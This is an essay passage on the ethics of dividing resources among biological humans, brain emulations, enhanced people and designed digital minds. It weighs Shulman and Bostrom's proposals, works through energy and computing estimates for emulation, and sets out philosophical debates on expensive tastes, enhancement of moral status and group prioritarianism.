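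Each extra site multiplies life expectancy by 100, a far better return on safety spending than any biological person could get. This still doesn't undermine policy C, because a ten-thousandth of resources would be enough for a few dozen sites. After that, the remaining danger comes from events that hit every site at once, such as a war or a flaw in the software that all the copies need. Whoever controls the hardware is another danger. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds and replace them with more productive ones. An emulated person with no income of their own might face the same pressure, so a guaranteed share of resources could matter more to them than more sites.

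Running faster gives a person more subjective time before a disaster that back-ups can't protect against. In the earlier example, shared disasters limited even the richest people to about a million years on average. A person running ten times as fast would live about ten million subjective years in that time.

Back-ups are worth having only if the restored person is the same person who made them. If a copy is someone else, a back-up is more like a will than a life-saving treatment.

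### Running as several copies

An emulated person wouldn't have to wait for an accident to start a second copy, which would be as easy as copying a file. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this case, which they call fission. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat an otherwise untreatable illness, and the patient survives. Suppose they instead moved each half into a different empty head. Both of the people who woke up would remember the same childhood, and either would apparently have been the original patient if the other didn't exist.

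The two can't both be the original in the ordinary sense. If one is hungry and the other isn't, the original would be hungry and not hungry at once. David Lewis defended the view that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, as two bus routes can share a street before they part. On this view, both survive.

In 2019 Shulman showed how much this could matter to someone who holds a person-affecting view. His argument goes roughly like this:

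1. On a strict person-affecting view, only people who will exist whatever we choose count.
2. If everyone who results from fission is the original person, then copies of people alive today count as people who already exist.
3. Copying can go on for as long as there is hardware to run the copies.
4. So if people alive today become the source of a vast number of future minds, a person-affecting view can give as much weight to the far future as other views do.

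If Shulman's argument works, existing humans could themselves use the vast resources that policy C leaves to digital minds. Each could run a million copies at ordinary speed under policy C, which is 0.01% of the ten billion they could run under policy A. The limits on speed don't cap the resources a person could use, because each copy can run on its own computer. Even the largest fund might not be enough for a person with a thousand copies, all running a million times as fast as a biological brain, who could live through the equivalent of 10²¹ ordinary lifetimes before the stars burned out.

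The rival view is that fission is death. The two people can't both be the original and neither has a better claim, so the original no longer exists. Copying yourself would then replace you with new people, whom a person-affecting view gives no reason to create. Shulman accepts that if fission is death, his argument changes very little. But the rival view implies that a technician who fails to start one of two copies saves your life. Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters, and that someone about to divide should regard division as about as good as ordinary survival, even if strictly speaking neither person would be them.

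But this doesn't show that a million copies are a million times as good for you as one. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If a million copies sat in identical rooms having identical thoughts, it is doubtful that the original would gain anything. If the copies lived different lives, they would soon become different people, much as a person's connection to their distant future self can fade.

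Most people probably wouldn't give up half their comfort so that ten thousand copies of themselves could live comfortably somewhere else. This suggests that copying is a weak reason for people now to want more than a ten-thousandth of resources. It would be a much stronger reason once the copies existed, because each would be a person who wanted to go on living and needed hardware to do it.

### Editing, and digital minds designed to be happy

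An emulated person could change their own mind much more easily than a biological one. Sotala writes that an upload might reproduce the effects of a drug or an operation by altering their simulated neurons. If the change went badly, they could restore a back-up. They could also try thousands of changes on copies of themselves and delete the copies that turned out worse, but this would be disturbing because the copies would be people with as much to lose as the original.

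An upload might be kept from getting bored or tired without editing its mind. Sotala describes saving a copy of an upload while it is rested and keen, running the upload until it tires, and then replacing it with the saved copy. This would be useful to an employer, but the restored copy would not remember the work done since it was saved.

Some edits could remove an upload's wish to reverse them. In Sotala's example, an upload who cannot bear the death of friends edits in the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards the upload has no wish to undo the change, because nothing seems wrong. Designers can also build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, while an upload inherits a brain that perhaps nobody fully understands.

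Edits that do work would be good for policy C. A change that raised baseline happiness would take little hardware once somebody had developed it, so people could have it under either policy.

Even after editing, an emulated person would probably get less welfare from the same hardware than a digital mind designed for high welfare. They would start with the human tendency to get used to good things. They would also use some of their hardware to run parts of the brain that contribute little to welfare. Shulman and Bostrom point to the large area of cortex that processes detailed images, since blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. A designer could leave such parts out, and could also choose a different size of mind if human-sized ones were not the most efficient.

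Small advantages like these multiply. Suppose three quarters of an emulated brain's computing does nothing for its welfare. A designed mind that leaves out that computing and spends its time in states five times as pleasant would get 20 times as much welfare from the same hardware.

An emulated person could make some of the same savings. Someone who spends most of the day talking might accept blurrier eyesight, though a painter wouldn't. But people upload to go on living as themselves, and someone who gave up their eyesight, their capacity for grief and their old ambitions for efficiency would have kept little of what they wanted to save. An emulated person may still want things that are hard to provide, such as a trip to Venice with their husband, whereas a mind could be designed to want only things that are easy to provide.

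The argument for policy C fits emulated people awkwardly. A total utilitarian would still rather give resources to the designed minds, which benefit more from each unit. But an emulated person may also keep benefiting from more resources long after a biological person would have had enough. Their loss of the other 99.99% would be just as large even though designed minds use resources more efficiently.

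### Where equal moral status follows, and where it doesn't

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of substrate non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in how they came to exist.

A faithful emulation running at ordinary speed is the clearest case. If it has the same experiences as the biological person, its pain counts as much, and a government could not justify taking away its property or vote on the grounds that it runs on silicon. By the companion principle, a copy made yesterday has the same moral status as one that remembers a real childhood. Both conclusions depend on emulations being conscious. Someone who thinks only living cells can produce experience can accept the principle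 but deny that it covers any emulation.

Equal moral status doesn't imply equal shares. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Equal incomes might then leave the human starving and the digital minds rich, and giving resources to whoever benefits most would leave the human with nothing.

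It also doesn't imply that people may copy themselves as often as they like. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably limit this, or make parents prove that they could support the children. If such rules would be fair to biological humans with that ability, they can be fair to emulated ones. A person who made a thousand copies before an election might also have to share one vote with them.

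The principle is less useful for comparing an emulated human with a designed digital mind. Both run on computers, but they may function very differently, so the principle doesn't imply that they have the same moral status. Nor does this difference imply that the human's is higher. Shulman and Bostrom accept that very different minds may call for different treatment, but they deny that this could justify giving less weight to a mind whose needs are morally weightier than a human's.

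The principle also creates a problem inside the human share. If emulated people are still human, they are entitled to part of the 0.01% that policy C sets aside for humans. If half of humanity uploads and the other half stays biological, a rule that sends resources wherever they produce the most welfare would give nearly all the human share to the uploaded half, for the same reasons that it would give nearly everything else to digital minds. To protect the biological half, humans would need a second compromise like policy C among themselves.

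## What each kind of human mind needs in energy and computing

Uploaded people have the better claim to the human share on efficiency grounds only if they need fewer resources than biological people. At present a faithful emulation would probably need far more. Energy is a convenient way to compare the two, because food, houses and computers all take energy to make and run.

### What a living person uses

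A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, which it gets from food. But humanity uses about 20 trillion watts in total, or roughly 2,400 per person. People in the United States use about 9,000 watts each.

Most of the 2,400 watts goes to heating and cooling buildings, moving people and goods, and making things like steel, cement and fertiliser. The brain's 20 watts are less than 1% of the total. A drug that halved the amount of food people needed would barely change that total, while an American who adopted the world's average way of life would use 6,600 fewer watts.

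An ageless person would need as much energy each year as the average person uses today, plus an unknown amount for the treatment. If the treatment doubled a person's energy use, the total would be 4,800 watts, about half of what an American uses now. But over an expected life of 1,430 years, the person would use about 36 times as much energy as somebody who lives for 80 years at today's average.

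### How much computing an emulation needs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues note that its estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, per second, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. According to Sotala, Sandberg and Bostrom thought 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ most likely. In his 2003 essay, Bostrom used 10¹⁷, which he called a typical estimate of the brain's processing power.

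A simple calculation shows where such numbers come from. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so software that updates every synapse each tenth of a millisecond makes 10¹⁸ updates a second. But most neurons are silent at any given moment, so the software could instead update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If each neuron fires about once a second, that takes 10¹⁴ updates a second. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because keeping track of the signals also takes computing. The more realistic models of neurons also change continuously, so software can't skip the quiet periods.

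Adding biological detail further increases the computing needed. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a "moderately complex" case in which each neuron has five separate parts and synapses briefly become weaker or stronger after use. They think a computer like xAI's Colossus, which can in theory perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, could run it. Even this emulation would have a serious defect as a way for a person to go on living, because it could not form new memories. It leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store them.

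### From operations to watts

Three steps turn these estimates into watts:

1. In 2024 the most efficient AI chip performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations a second for each watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).
2. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Two years of that doubles the figure to about 4 × 10¹² in 2026.
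3. An emulation that needs 10¹⁷ operations a second therefore draws 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹²), or 25,000 watts.

The table does the same for other levels of detail. The last column shows how much more efficient chips would have to become for the emulation to use no more than the 2,400 watts that an average living person uses.

| Operations a second | What the estimate assumes | Power with 2026 chips | Improvement needed |
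|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Groups of neurons, each treated as one unit | 250 W | none |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's figure for the brain's processing power | 25,000 W | 10 times |
| 10¹⁸ | Every neuron and synapse, in a simple form | 250,000 W | 100 times |
| 10²⁰ | Neurons with several parts, synapses that change briefly | 25 million W | 10,000 times |
| 10²² | Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 2.5 billion W | a million times |
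| 10²⁵ | Chemical reactions inside the neurons as well | 2.5 trillion W | a billion times |

An emulated person would now use as much energy as a living one if the emulation needed about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and more if it needed more. Nearly all the estimates of the computing needed are higher than that. At 10²⁵ operations a second, eight emulated people would use as much energy as all of humanity does today.

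These figures also apply to a biological person with a computer attached to their brain. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Attaching one would raise an average person's energy use by 30%. If Bostrom's estimate is right, it would add only 1% to their brain's processing power. Doubling the brain's processing power would take 25,000 watts, compared with the 20 watts the brain uses.

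Electricity also costs less than hardware at present. About a hundred H100s would be needed to reach 10¹⁷ operations a second. At roughly $25,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million and last perhaps five years. Sotala reports Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast that a million dollars would buy enough computing for an emulation sometime between 2019 and 2044. The early date was too optimistic even for their lowest likely estimate of the computing required, 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would take a thousand H100s, or about $25 million.

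### What a simulation of this size used in practice

The conversion to watts assumes that chips run at full speed, which they rarely do when simulating brains. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. They used 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The whole machine draws about 42 million watts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so the simulation's share was roughly 34 million watts, enough to supply 14,000 average people. If the simulation ran more slowly than a living brain, as most simulations of this size have, each second of simulated brain activity took even more energy.

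The simulation performed about 700 million operations per joule of energy (a joule is one watt for one second). On the standard benchmark, which suits supercomputers much better, LineShine performs 52 billion per joule. Neurons are hard to simulate efficiently because they send many tiny messages to scattered places. The average message was 357 bytes long, and Feng and colleagues calculate that sending such messages one at a time would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity. Bundling the messages avoided much of this problem, but the processors still spent a lot of time waiting for data from memory.

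This problem may get worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing power has tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. An emulation might therefore benefit from better chips more slowly than the 40% trend suggests.

Feng and colleagues' model is also much simpler than a person's brain. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions, then filled in the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn. Because the synapses are random, the software can recreate them from a short code as needed instead of storing them, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a test. An emulation of a particular person couldn't do this, because that person's memories depend on exactly which synapses they have.

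### How far physics allows chips to improve

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum depends only on temperature:

**energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2.**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T, in this formula only, is the temperature. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The best chips in 2026 use about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, nearly a hundred million times as much. But an ordinary circuit erases many bits during one operation. If it erases a thousand, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule, about 80,000 times as many as the 2026 chips achieve.

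At that limit, an emulation that needs 10¹⁷ operations a second would run on a third of a watt, and one that needs 10²⁰ on about 300 watts. Both figures are well below the power an average person uses today. But an emulation that needs 10²² would draw 30,000 watts, and one that needs 10²⁵ would draw 30 million. The break-even point is a little under 10²¹ operations a second. If emulating a person takes more than that, no ordinary computer at room temperature could do it with less energy than an average person uses today.

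The limit is lower for a colder computer, though on Earth the cooling would use up the energy saved. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a large one. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before the limit, because they need a margin above it to work reliably.

The same law gives a reason to doubt that a mind needs as much computing as the highest estimates suggest. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An emulation that performs 10²⁵ operations a second exceeds that number more than a thousandfold, mostly because it calculates chemistry that happens by itself in a living cell. An emulation may be able to leave out much of this chemistry, but nobody has yet shown which parts a person could do without.

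### Whether digital minds will be cheaper to keep

Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of hardware for digital minds to fall "well below the cost of supporting a human brain and body". In their example of the human and the ten digital minds, the human needs 120 times as much energy as each digital mind. If the human uses 2,400 watts, each digital mind uses 20 watts.

With 2026 chips, 20 watts powers 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, which may already be nearly enough for a mind not copied from a brain. Sotala lists estimates of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ operations a second for such minds, whose designers can use any method that works. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) projects that the number of digital minds will reach billions by 2050 and that computing power is unlikely to limit it. Shiller counts systems by visible traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so his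 figures don't show how much computing a conscious mind needs.

An emulated person who needs 10¹⁷ operations a second could run on 20 watts only if chips became 1,250 times more efficient. If chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year and emulations benefit fully, this would take about 21 years, plus about seven more for each tenfold increase in the operations needed. Matching the 2,400 watts of a living person would take about seven years at 10¹⁷ operations a second and about 27 at 10²⁰.

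Shulman and Bostrom also point out that virtual goods are usually cheaper than physical ones, and this part of their argument is strong. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, or about 125 watts with today's chips. That could replace a house, a car and most of the other things that account for a living person's 2,400 watts. So the claim looks right for designed minds and plausible for emulations that need up to about 10²⁰ operations a second, but it is probably wrong for those that need 10²² or more.

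Some published comparisons make the gap look far bigger than this. An entry on the EA Forum quotes an estimate that the reachable stars could support 10⁵⁸ digital lives but only 10³⁵ biological ones. Most of such a gap can come from assuming that biological people would leave most starlight unused, rather than from the needs of their bodies. In his 2003 essay, Bostrom supposed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, or enough computing for 10²⁵ minds. If the star is as bright as the Sun, each of those minds uses about 38 watts, around a sixtieth of what a living person uses. But 10¹⁰ is only about as many people as live on Earth, and they would use almost none of the star's light. If people could collect all of it, it would supply enough energy for more than 10²³ of them.

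### How large a 0.01% share is

The world economy now produces roughly $120 trillion a year. A 0.01% share of that is $12 billion, or $1.50 for each person on Earth. For humans to keep their present average income of about $15,000 on that share, output would have to grow ten-thousandfold, which would take about 310 years at 3% growth a year, or 35 years at 30%.

A ten-thousandth of present energy use is 0.25 watts per person, enough to run about an eightieth of a brain. For the same share to provide 2,400 watts per person, the economy would have to use 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Output can grow faster than energy use, and often has. But if humans under policy C are to use as much energy as they do now, the economy will almost certainly have to collect most of its energy in space.

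The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A ten-thousandth of that, split among eight billion people, is 4.8 trillion watts each, or about a quarter of the energy that all of humanity uses today. The earlier examples, in which people under policy C could consume a million times subsistence, need far less. Even if subsistence takes 2,400 watts, the economy in those examples would use only about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output.

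The table shows what 4.8 trillion watts would buy each kind of person with 2026 chips.

| Kind of person | Power needed | What the share would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 2,400 W | An 80-year life's energy in just over a second |
| Ageless | 4,800 W, if treatment doubles energy use | 1,430 years' energy in 45 seconds |
| With attached computing of 10¹⁷ operations a second | 27,400 W | 190 million times as much attached computing |
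| Emulated, at 10¹⁷ | 25,000 W | 190 million times normal speed |
| Emulated, at 10¹⁸ | 250,000 W | 19 million times normal speed |
| Emulated, at 10²² | 2.5 billion W | 1,900 times normal speed |
| Emulated, at 10²⁵ | 2.5 trillion W | About twice normal speed |

A biological person, whether or not they age, could hardly find a use for so much energy. They might want a luxury as large as a private moon, but they could not run out of food, heating or medicine.

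Whether an emulated person would need a larger share of resources depends on how much computing the emulation needs. Suppose nobody can run faster than a million times normal speed. If an emulation needs 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second to run at normal speed, people could reach that maximum under policy C, and having all the Sun's energy would not make them any faster. At 10²², they could reach only 1,900 times normal speed under policy C, but could reach the maximum under policy A. At 10²⁵, they would run at about twice normal speed under policy C and 19,000 times normal speed under policy A. Better chips would narrow these gaps. Near the Landauer limit, even an emulation that needs 10²⁵ operations a second could run 160,000 times as fast as a brain on its 0.01% share.

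The time signals take to cross the computer may limit speed more than energy does. Signals take roughly ten milliseconds to cross a brain. In an emulation running a million times as fast, they would have to cross the computer in ten nanoseconds, enough time for light to travel only three metres. With today's chips, an emulated person who needs 10¹⁷ operations a second at normal speed would draw 25 billion watts when running a million times faster, about as much as 25 large power stations produce. Nobody could fit that much equipment into three metres, or keep it cool. Running at a thousand times normal speed is much more practical, since it takes 25 million watts and the computer can be up to three kilometres across.

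Having ten thousand times as much energy doesn't change these limits. Once an emulated person is running as fast as the computer's size allows, they can use more energy on running their mind only by enlarging that mind or making more copies. If each copy runs at normal speed and needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, each person could run 190 million copies under policy C and 1.9 trillion under policy A.

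## A person who enhances in order to claim more

If resources go wherever they produce the most welfare, people have a reason to become better at turning resources into welfare. A human who got as much welfare from each unit of resources as a super-beneficiary would have an equally strong claim, and might get far more than a share of policy C's 0.01%. Whether this works depends on the rule for dividing resources.

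Suppose that Mara and Tom share 1,100 units of resources equally, and each gets one unit of welfare from every unit of resources. Mara then takes an enhancement that lets her get ten, and Tom decides against it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that returns don't diminish and that the enhancement is free for now.

### How five rules divide the resources

| Rule | Mara's resources | Tom's resources | Mara's welfare | Tom's welfare |
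|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the enhancement | 550 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Greatest total welfare | 1,100 | 0 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Greatest total for people who exist anyway | 1,100 | 0 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Priority to the worse off | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Equal welfare | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal resources | 550 | 550 | 5,500 | 550 |

A total utilitarian leaves Tom with nothing. The person-affecting version gives the same result here, because Mara and Tom both already exist.

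The priority rule in the table adds up the square roots of people's welfare, which gives some extra weight to the worse off. Mara still gets ten times Tom's resources and has a hundred times his welfare, because she gains so much more from each unit. If the rule used logarithms, which favour the worse off more strongly, they would have 550 units each again.

Under equal welfare, Mara has to hand over 450 units, yet both end up better off than before. Nobody can claim more resources by enhancing under this rule, but everyone has a reason to hope that others will enhance. Under equal resources, Tom stays where he was and Mara keeps whatever she gains.

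Enhancement therefore gets Mara a larger share only if the rule rewards efficiency, and only until someone more efficient arrives. Suppose a digital mind that gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of resources joins them. A total utilitarian would now give it everything, leaving Mara no better off than Tom. Under the priority rule, it would get about 1,088 units, Mara 11 and Tom 1. An equal split would give each of them a third, though that share would shrink with every new claimant, including copies.

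### When to upgrade a human and when to build a new mind

Enhancements will usually take resources, and changing an existing brain may well take more than designing a new mind from scratch. Suppose 1,000 more units of resources become available. Upgrading a human uses 200 of them and building a digital mind uses 20, and either would then get ten units of welfare from each remaining unit.

| Use of the 1,000 units | Total welfare added | Welfare added for people who exist anyway |
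|---|---|---|
| Give them to an unenhanced human | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Upgrade the human, who gets the other 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Build a digital mind, which gets the other 980 | 9,800 | 0 |

A total utilitarian would build the digital mind. Upgrading the human would be better only if it took fewer than 20 units of resources, or if the upgraded human got more than 12.25 units of welfare from each unit.

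With a much larger budget, one-off resource requirements hardly matter. If a million units were available, the two options would differ by less than 0.02%, so even a slight difference in efficiency would determine which is better. In the earlier example of an emulated person, efficiency favored the designed mind, which got 20 times as much welfare from the same hardware. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer the designed mind even if upgrading the human took no resources.

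The answer changes if the human has resources that nobody else can take. Suppose an unenhanced person has a protected income of 1,000 units. Spending 200 units from elsewhere on upgrading this person raises their welfare from 1,000 to 10,000, a gain of 9,000. Spending the same 200 on a new digital mind adds only 1,800. The upgrade is the better use of resources as long as it costs less than 920 units. Humans under policy C would have protected incomes, so a total utilitarian who had accepted policy C would want them to enhance, and might even help pay for it.

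The person-affecting view favours upgrading from the start, because only upgrading benefits someone who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom think the gains from running faster matter especially on this view for the same reason.

But the human has this advantage only over minds that nobody has created yet. If the digital mind already exists, giving it all 1,000 units produces 10,000 units of welfare, while the upgrade produces 8,000, so a person-affecting view favours the digital mind. The order of events therefore matters a great deal. Humans who upgraded before anybody built such minds would already have used the resources needed for conversion, and would compete with the digital minds on equal terms.

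A strict person-affecting view also has implausible consequences. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version gives extra weight to existing people. In this example, counting their gains 23% more than those of new minds would be enough to favour the upgrade.

Priority to the worse off has the opposite effect if it covers possible people too. If each mind's welfare is counted as its square root, the best use of the 1,000 units is to build 25 digital minds and give each 20 units. Each then has a welfare of only 200, but together they count for more than three times as much as a single mind with a welfare of 9,800.

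### Louis and his expensive tastes

Tom could complain that he lost his 550 units because of something Mara chose to do to herself. Philosophers have debated a similar complaint since 1981, when Ronald Dworkin published a paper on equality of welfare. He imagined a society where everyone is equally well off until one member, Louis, deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, such as one for plovers' eggs and old claret. Ordinary food now satisfies him less, so a rule of equal welfare would require everyone else to give him money until he catches up.

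Dworkin thought this was unfair and concluded that society should aim for equal resources instead. Louis may live however he likes, but he has to do it with his own fair share of resources.

In 1989 Richard Arneson replied that egalitarians can refuse Louis extra resources without giving up on welfare. In his view, society owes people an equal opportunity for welfare. Louis had that opportunity and chose to make himself harder to please, so he has no claim to more. Someone who acquired the same tastes in childhood, without choosing them, might have a claim.

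G. A. Cohen argued in the same year that it matters whether a person could have avoided an expensive taste or could now get rid of it. He imagined Paul, who loves photography, an expensive hobby, and can't help hating fishing, a cheap one. Cohen thought Paul was unlucky and had a claim to help. Dworkin disagreed because he thought people should bear the cost of tastes they are glad to have, whether or not they chose them. Cohen later replied that someone can be glad to have a taste and still be unlucky that it is expensive.

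Louis needs more resources to stay as well off as he was, whereas Mara gets more welfare out of each unit. Someone who wanted equal welfare would therefore give Louis more resources and Mara fewer, while a total utilitarian would do the reverse. Arneson and Cohen would give Mara nothing extra, since they want to compensate people for being badly off through no fault of their own, and she isn't badly off.

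Tom's complaint is still reasonable, but a total utilitarian can't accept it. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, it makes no difference how Mara came to benefit so much from them. Anyone who thinks it does has already rejected the rule that gave her the larger share.

Dworkin's paper has another character, Jude, who is more like Mara. He is content with very little until he reads Hemingway and wants to see bullfights in Spain. He then needs more money than before to be as well off as other people, but still less than they need. Dworkin thought it would be wrong to refuse him. Similarly, if Mara had 100 units under equal welfare and Tom had 1,000, it would be hard to refuse her a little more for a new interest.

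Many real enhancements would make a person like both Mara and Louis. Greater intelligence might help someone get more out of a library but also leave them wanting a city on another planet. An ageless person might need constant treatment to stay alive, and few people would let them die just because they had chosen to depend on it. A child whose parents enhanced her before birth wouldn't have chosen her needs, so Arneson and Cohen would have to take her claim to extra resources seriously.

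### Whether enhancement could raise a person's moral status

Mara has a strong claim in this example because she gains a lot. She would have another if enhancement made her matter more, so that a gain to her counted for more than an equal gain to Tom. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", to distinguish it from a super-beneficiary.

Some philosophers think a person can't gain a higher moral status through enhancement. Douglas (2012) discusses David DeGrazia's tentative proposal that all sentient beings have the same moral status in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. On this view, we should normally save a human before a dog only because the human has more at stake. Allen Buchanan thinks that persons have a higher status than other animals, but that no status is higher than a person's. He counts anyone who can reason about how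 to act and answer for their actions as a person, and thinks that being much better at these things doesn't make someone more of a person.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be a higher threshold. A language school may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all present humans could be equals without having the highest possible status.

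Agar's evidence is that we already recognise three levels of moral status, in which rocks count for nothing, animals such as sheep count for something, and persons count for more. Agar thinks the levels probably don't stop with us, because reasoning could improve without limit. Buchanan objects that nobody can say what a being would have to do to reach the next level. Agar answers that we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning would already be capable of it.

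The three known levels of moral status, those of rocks, sheep and persons, are not much evidence for a fourth. Each step up also brings a new kind of ability. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can reason about right and wrong, unlike sheep. Getting ten times as much welfare from a meal doesn't seem to be a new kind of ability. A person with vastly enhanced intelligence would be a more plausible candidate for higher status than Mara.

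### Agar's worry about ordinary humans

If higher moral status is possible, ordinary humans may have reason to fear it. Jeff McMahan thinks it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town, so even persons don't have absolute protection. He suggests that beings with higher status might have stronger protection than we do, so that saving a certain number of human lives might justify killing one human but not one of those beings.

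Agar thinks these beings could also sacrifice humans merely to gain something. We perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and beings above us might be entitled to do the same to us. Agar assumes they would behave perfectly morally, so he worries that these sacrifices would be right. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, and he concludes that we shouldn't.

He also expects humans to get little in return. Researchers use monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would give an expensive treatment to a monkey while human patients were waiting.

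Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that our existence is bad for monkeys partly because people mistreat them. Agar has assumed that the higher beings would never mistreat anyone, so we can't infer from the monkeys' situation how humans would fare. Douglas adds that even if humans did lose overall, the value of the new lives might outweigh that loss. He imagines a world with animals but no people, and doubts that adding people would be wrong, even though it would harm the animals. The case for higher beings could be stronger if existing people became them, because those people would benefit too.

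That last point helps Mara but not Tom, who lost everything under the total utilitarian rule even though nobody's moral status changed. Agar's conflict can therefore arise even if Buchanan is right, as long as some people benefit far more from resources than others and the rule gives them a larger share for that reason.

Agar allows that humans might do well if there were enough to satisfy everyone's interests at once. Defenders of policy C hope for something similar. But enhanced people who can keep buying speed, copies or mental capacity may always have a use for more resources.

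### Pressure on people who decline

Tom may have good reasons to decline. He might doubt that he would survive the change as the same person, or fear that it would end his marriage. But if refusing costs him his whole income, he hardly has a choice.

If Tom gives in, he and Mara go back to 550 units each. Even if the enhancement used up 200 of each person's units, they would each end up with 3,500 units of welfare, far more than their original 550. So the pressure could leave Tom better off if the enhancement is as good for him as it is for her. But if he loses things he cares about more than what he gains, the pressure harms him.

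Unenhanced people could face other difficulties even with a secure income. *Moral Enhancement*, a paper on using medicine to improve people's motives, mentions the argument that more intelligent people would outcompete others for jobs or discriminate against them. Few people may need jobs by then, but discrimination could still be a problem.

According to *Moral enhancement and those left behind*, if moral enhancement became widespread, the standards for praise and blame would rise, and unenhanced people would find it much harder to do anything praiseworthy. This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of having kind neighbours.

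A guaranteed share of resources would remove most of the financial pressure. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans beside digital minds with how societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. If that is a good reason to protect humans from the claims of digital minds, it is also a good reason to protect Tom from Mara's claims.

### Hong's theory of value

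In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong looks for a theory on which only welfare matters but replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries would still make the world worse. To show the difficulty, Hong imagines replacing one happy human with ten digital minds that together use the same resources and each have a hundred times as much welfare. Total and average welfare both rise. Giving priority to worse-off individuals doesn't avoid the problem, because ten such lives still add more value than one human life. If each such replacement is an improvement, the best outcome is one in which all humans have been replaced.

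Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off groups. The value of an outcome is

**g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries),**

where g rises more and more slowly as a group's welfare increases. Suppose that g is the square root and that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources. The best division then gives humans about 0.1% of everything. If the super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, exactly as in policy C. With a logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

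The striking match with policy C isn't independent support for that policy, because the match depends on choosing both the square root and the factor of 10,000.

Hong adds that outcomes containing different groups can't be ranked against each other, so creating super-beneficiaries doesn't make the world better. But once they exist beside humans, letting humanity die out would make the world worse.

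How well this protects enhanced humans depends on which group they belong to. Suppose they get 100 times as much from each unit as unenhanced humans do, digital minds get 10,000 times as much, and g is the square root function.

| Enhanced humans count as | Digital minds get | Enhanced humans get | Unenhanced humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 1% | nothing |
| Super-beneficiaries | 99.99% | nothing | 0.01% |
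| A separate group | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

If enhanced people still count as humans, humanity's share rises a hundredfold, but all of it goes to the enhanced, because the formula adds up welfare within each group and so protects humanity as a whole rather than any particular human. Hong allows for giving priority to worse-off individuals within a group, which would leave the unenhanced with a little. If enhanced people count as super-beneficiaries instead, they lose their protection by enhancing, since the digital minds in that group are a hundred times as efficient.

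Treating enhanced people as a separate group gives the best result for both kinds of human, and it fits Hong's suggestion that the groups that matter often help to explain large differences in welfare. But Hong doesn't offer a full theory of which groups count, and the division of resources depends heavily on this. With a logarithm, each of the three groups would get a third of everything, even if only a few dozen people had enhanced themselves. Getting one's friends recognised as a group, if that were possible, would then be a much easier way than enhancement to claim more.

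Hong admits to a similar problem. The theory can imply that adding one mediocre life to a tiny group of very happy royals is better than doubling the welfare of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

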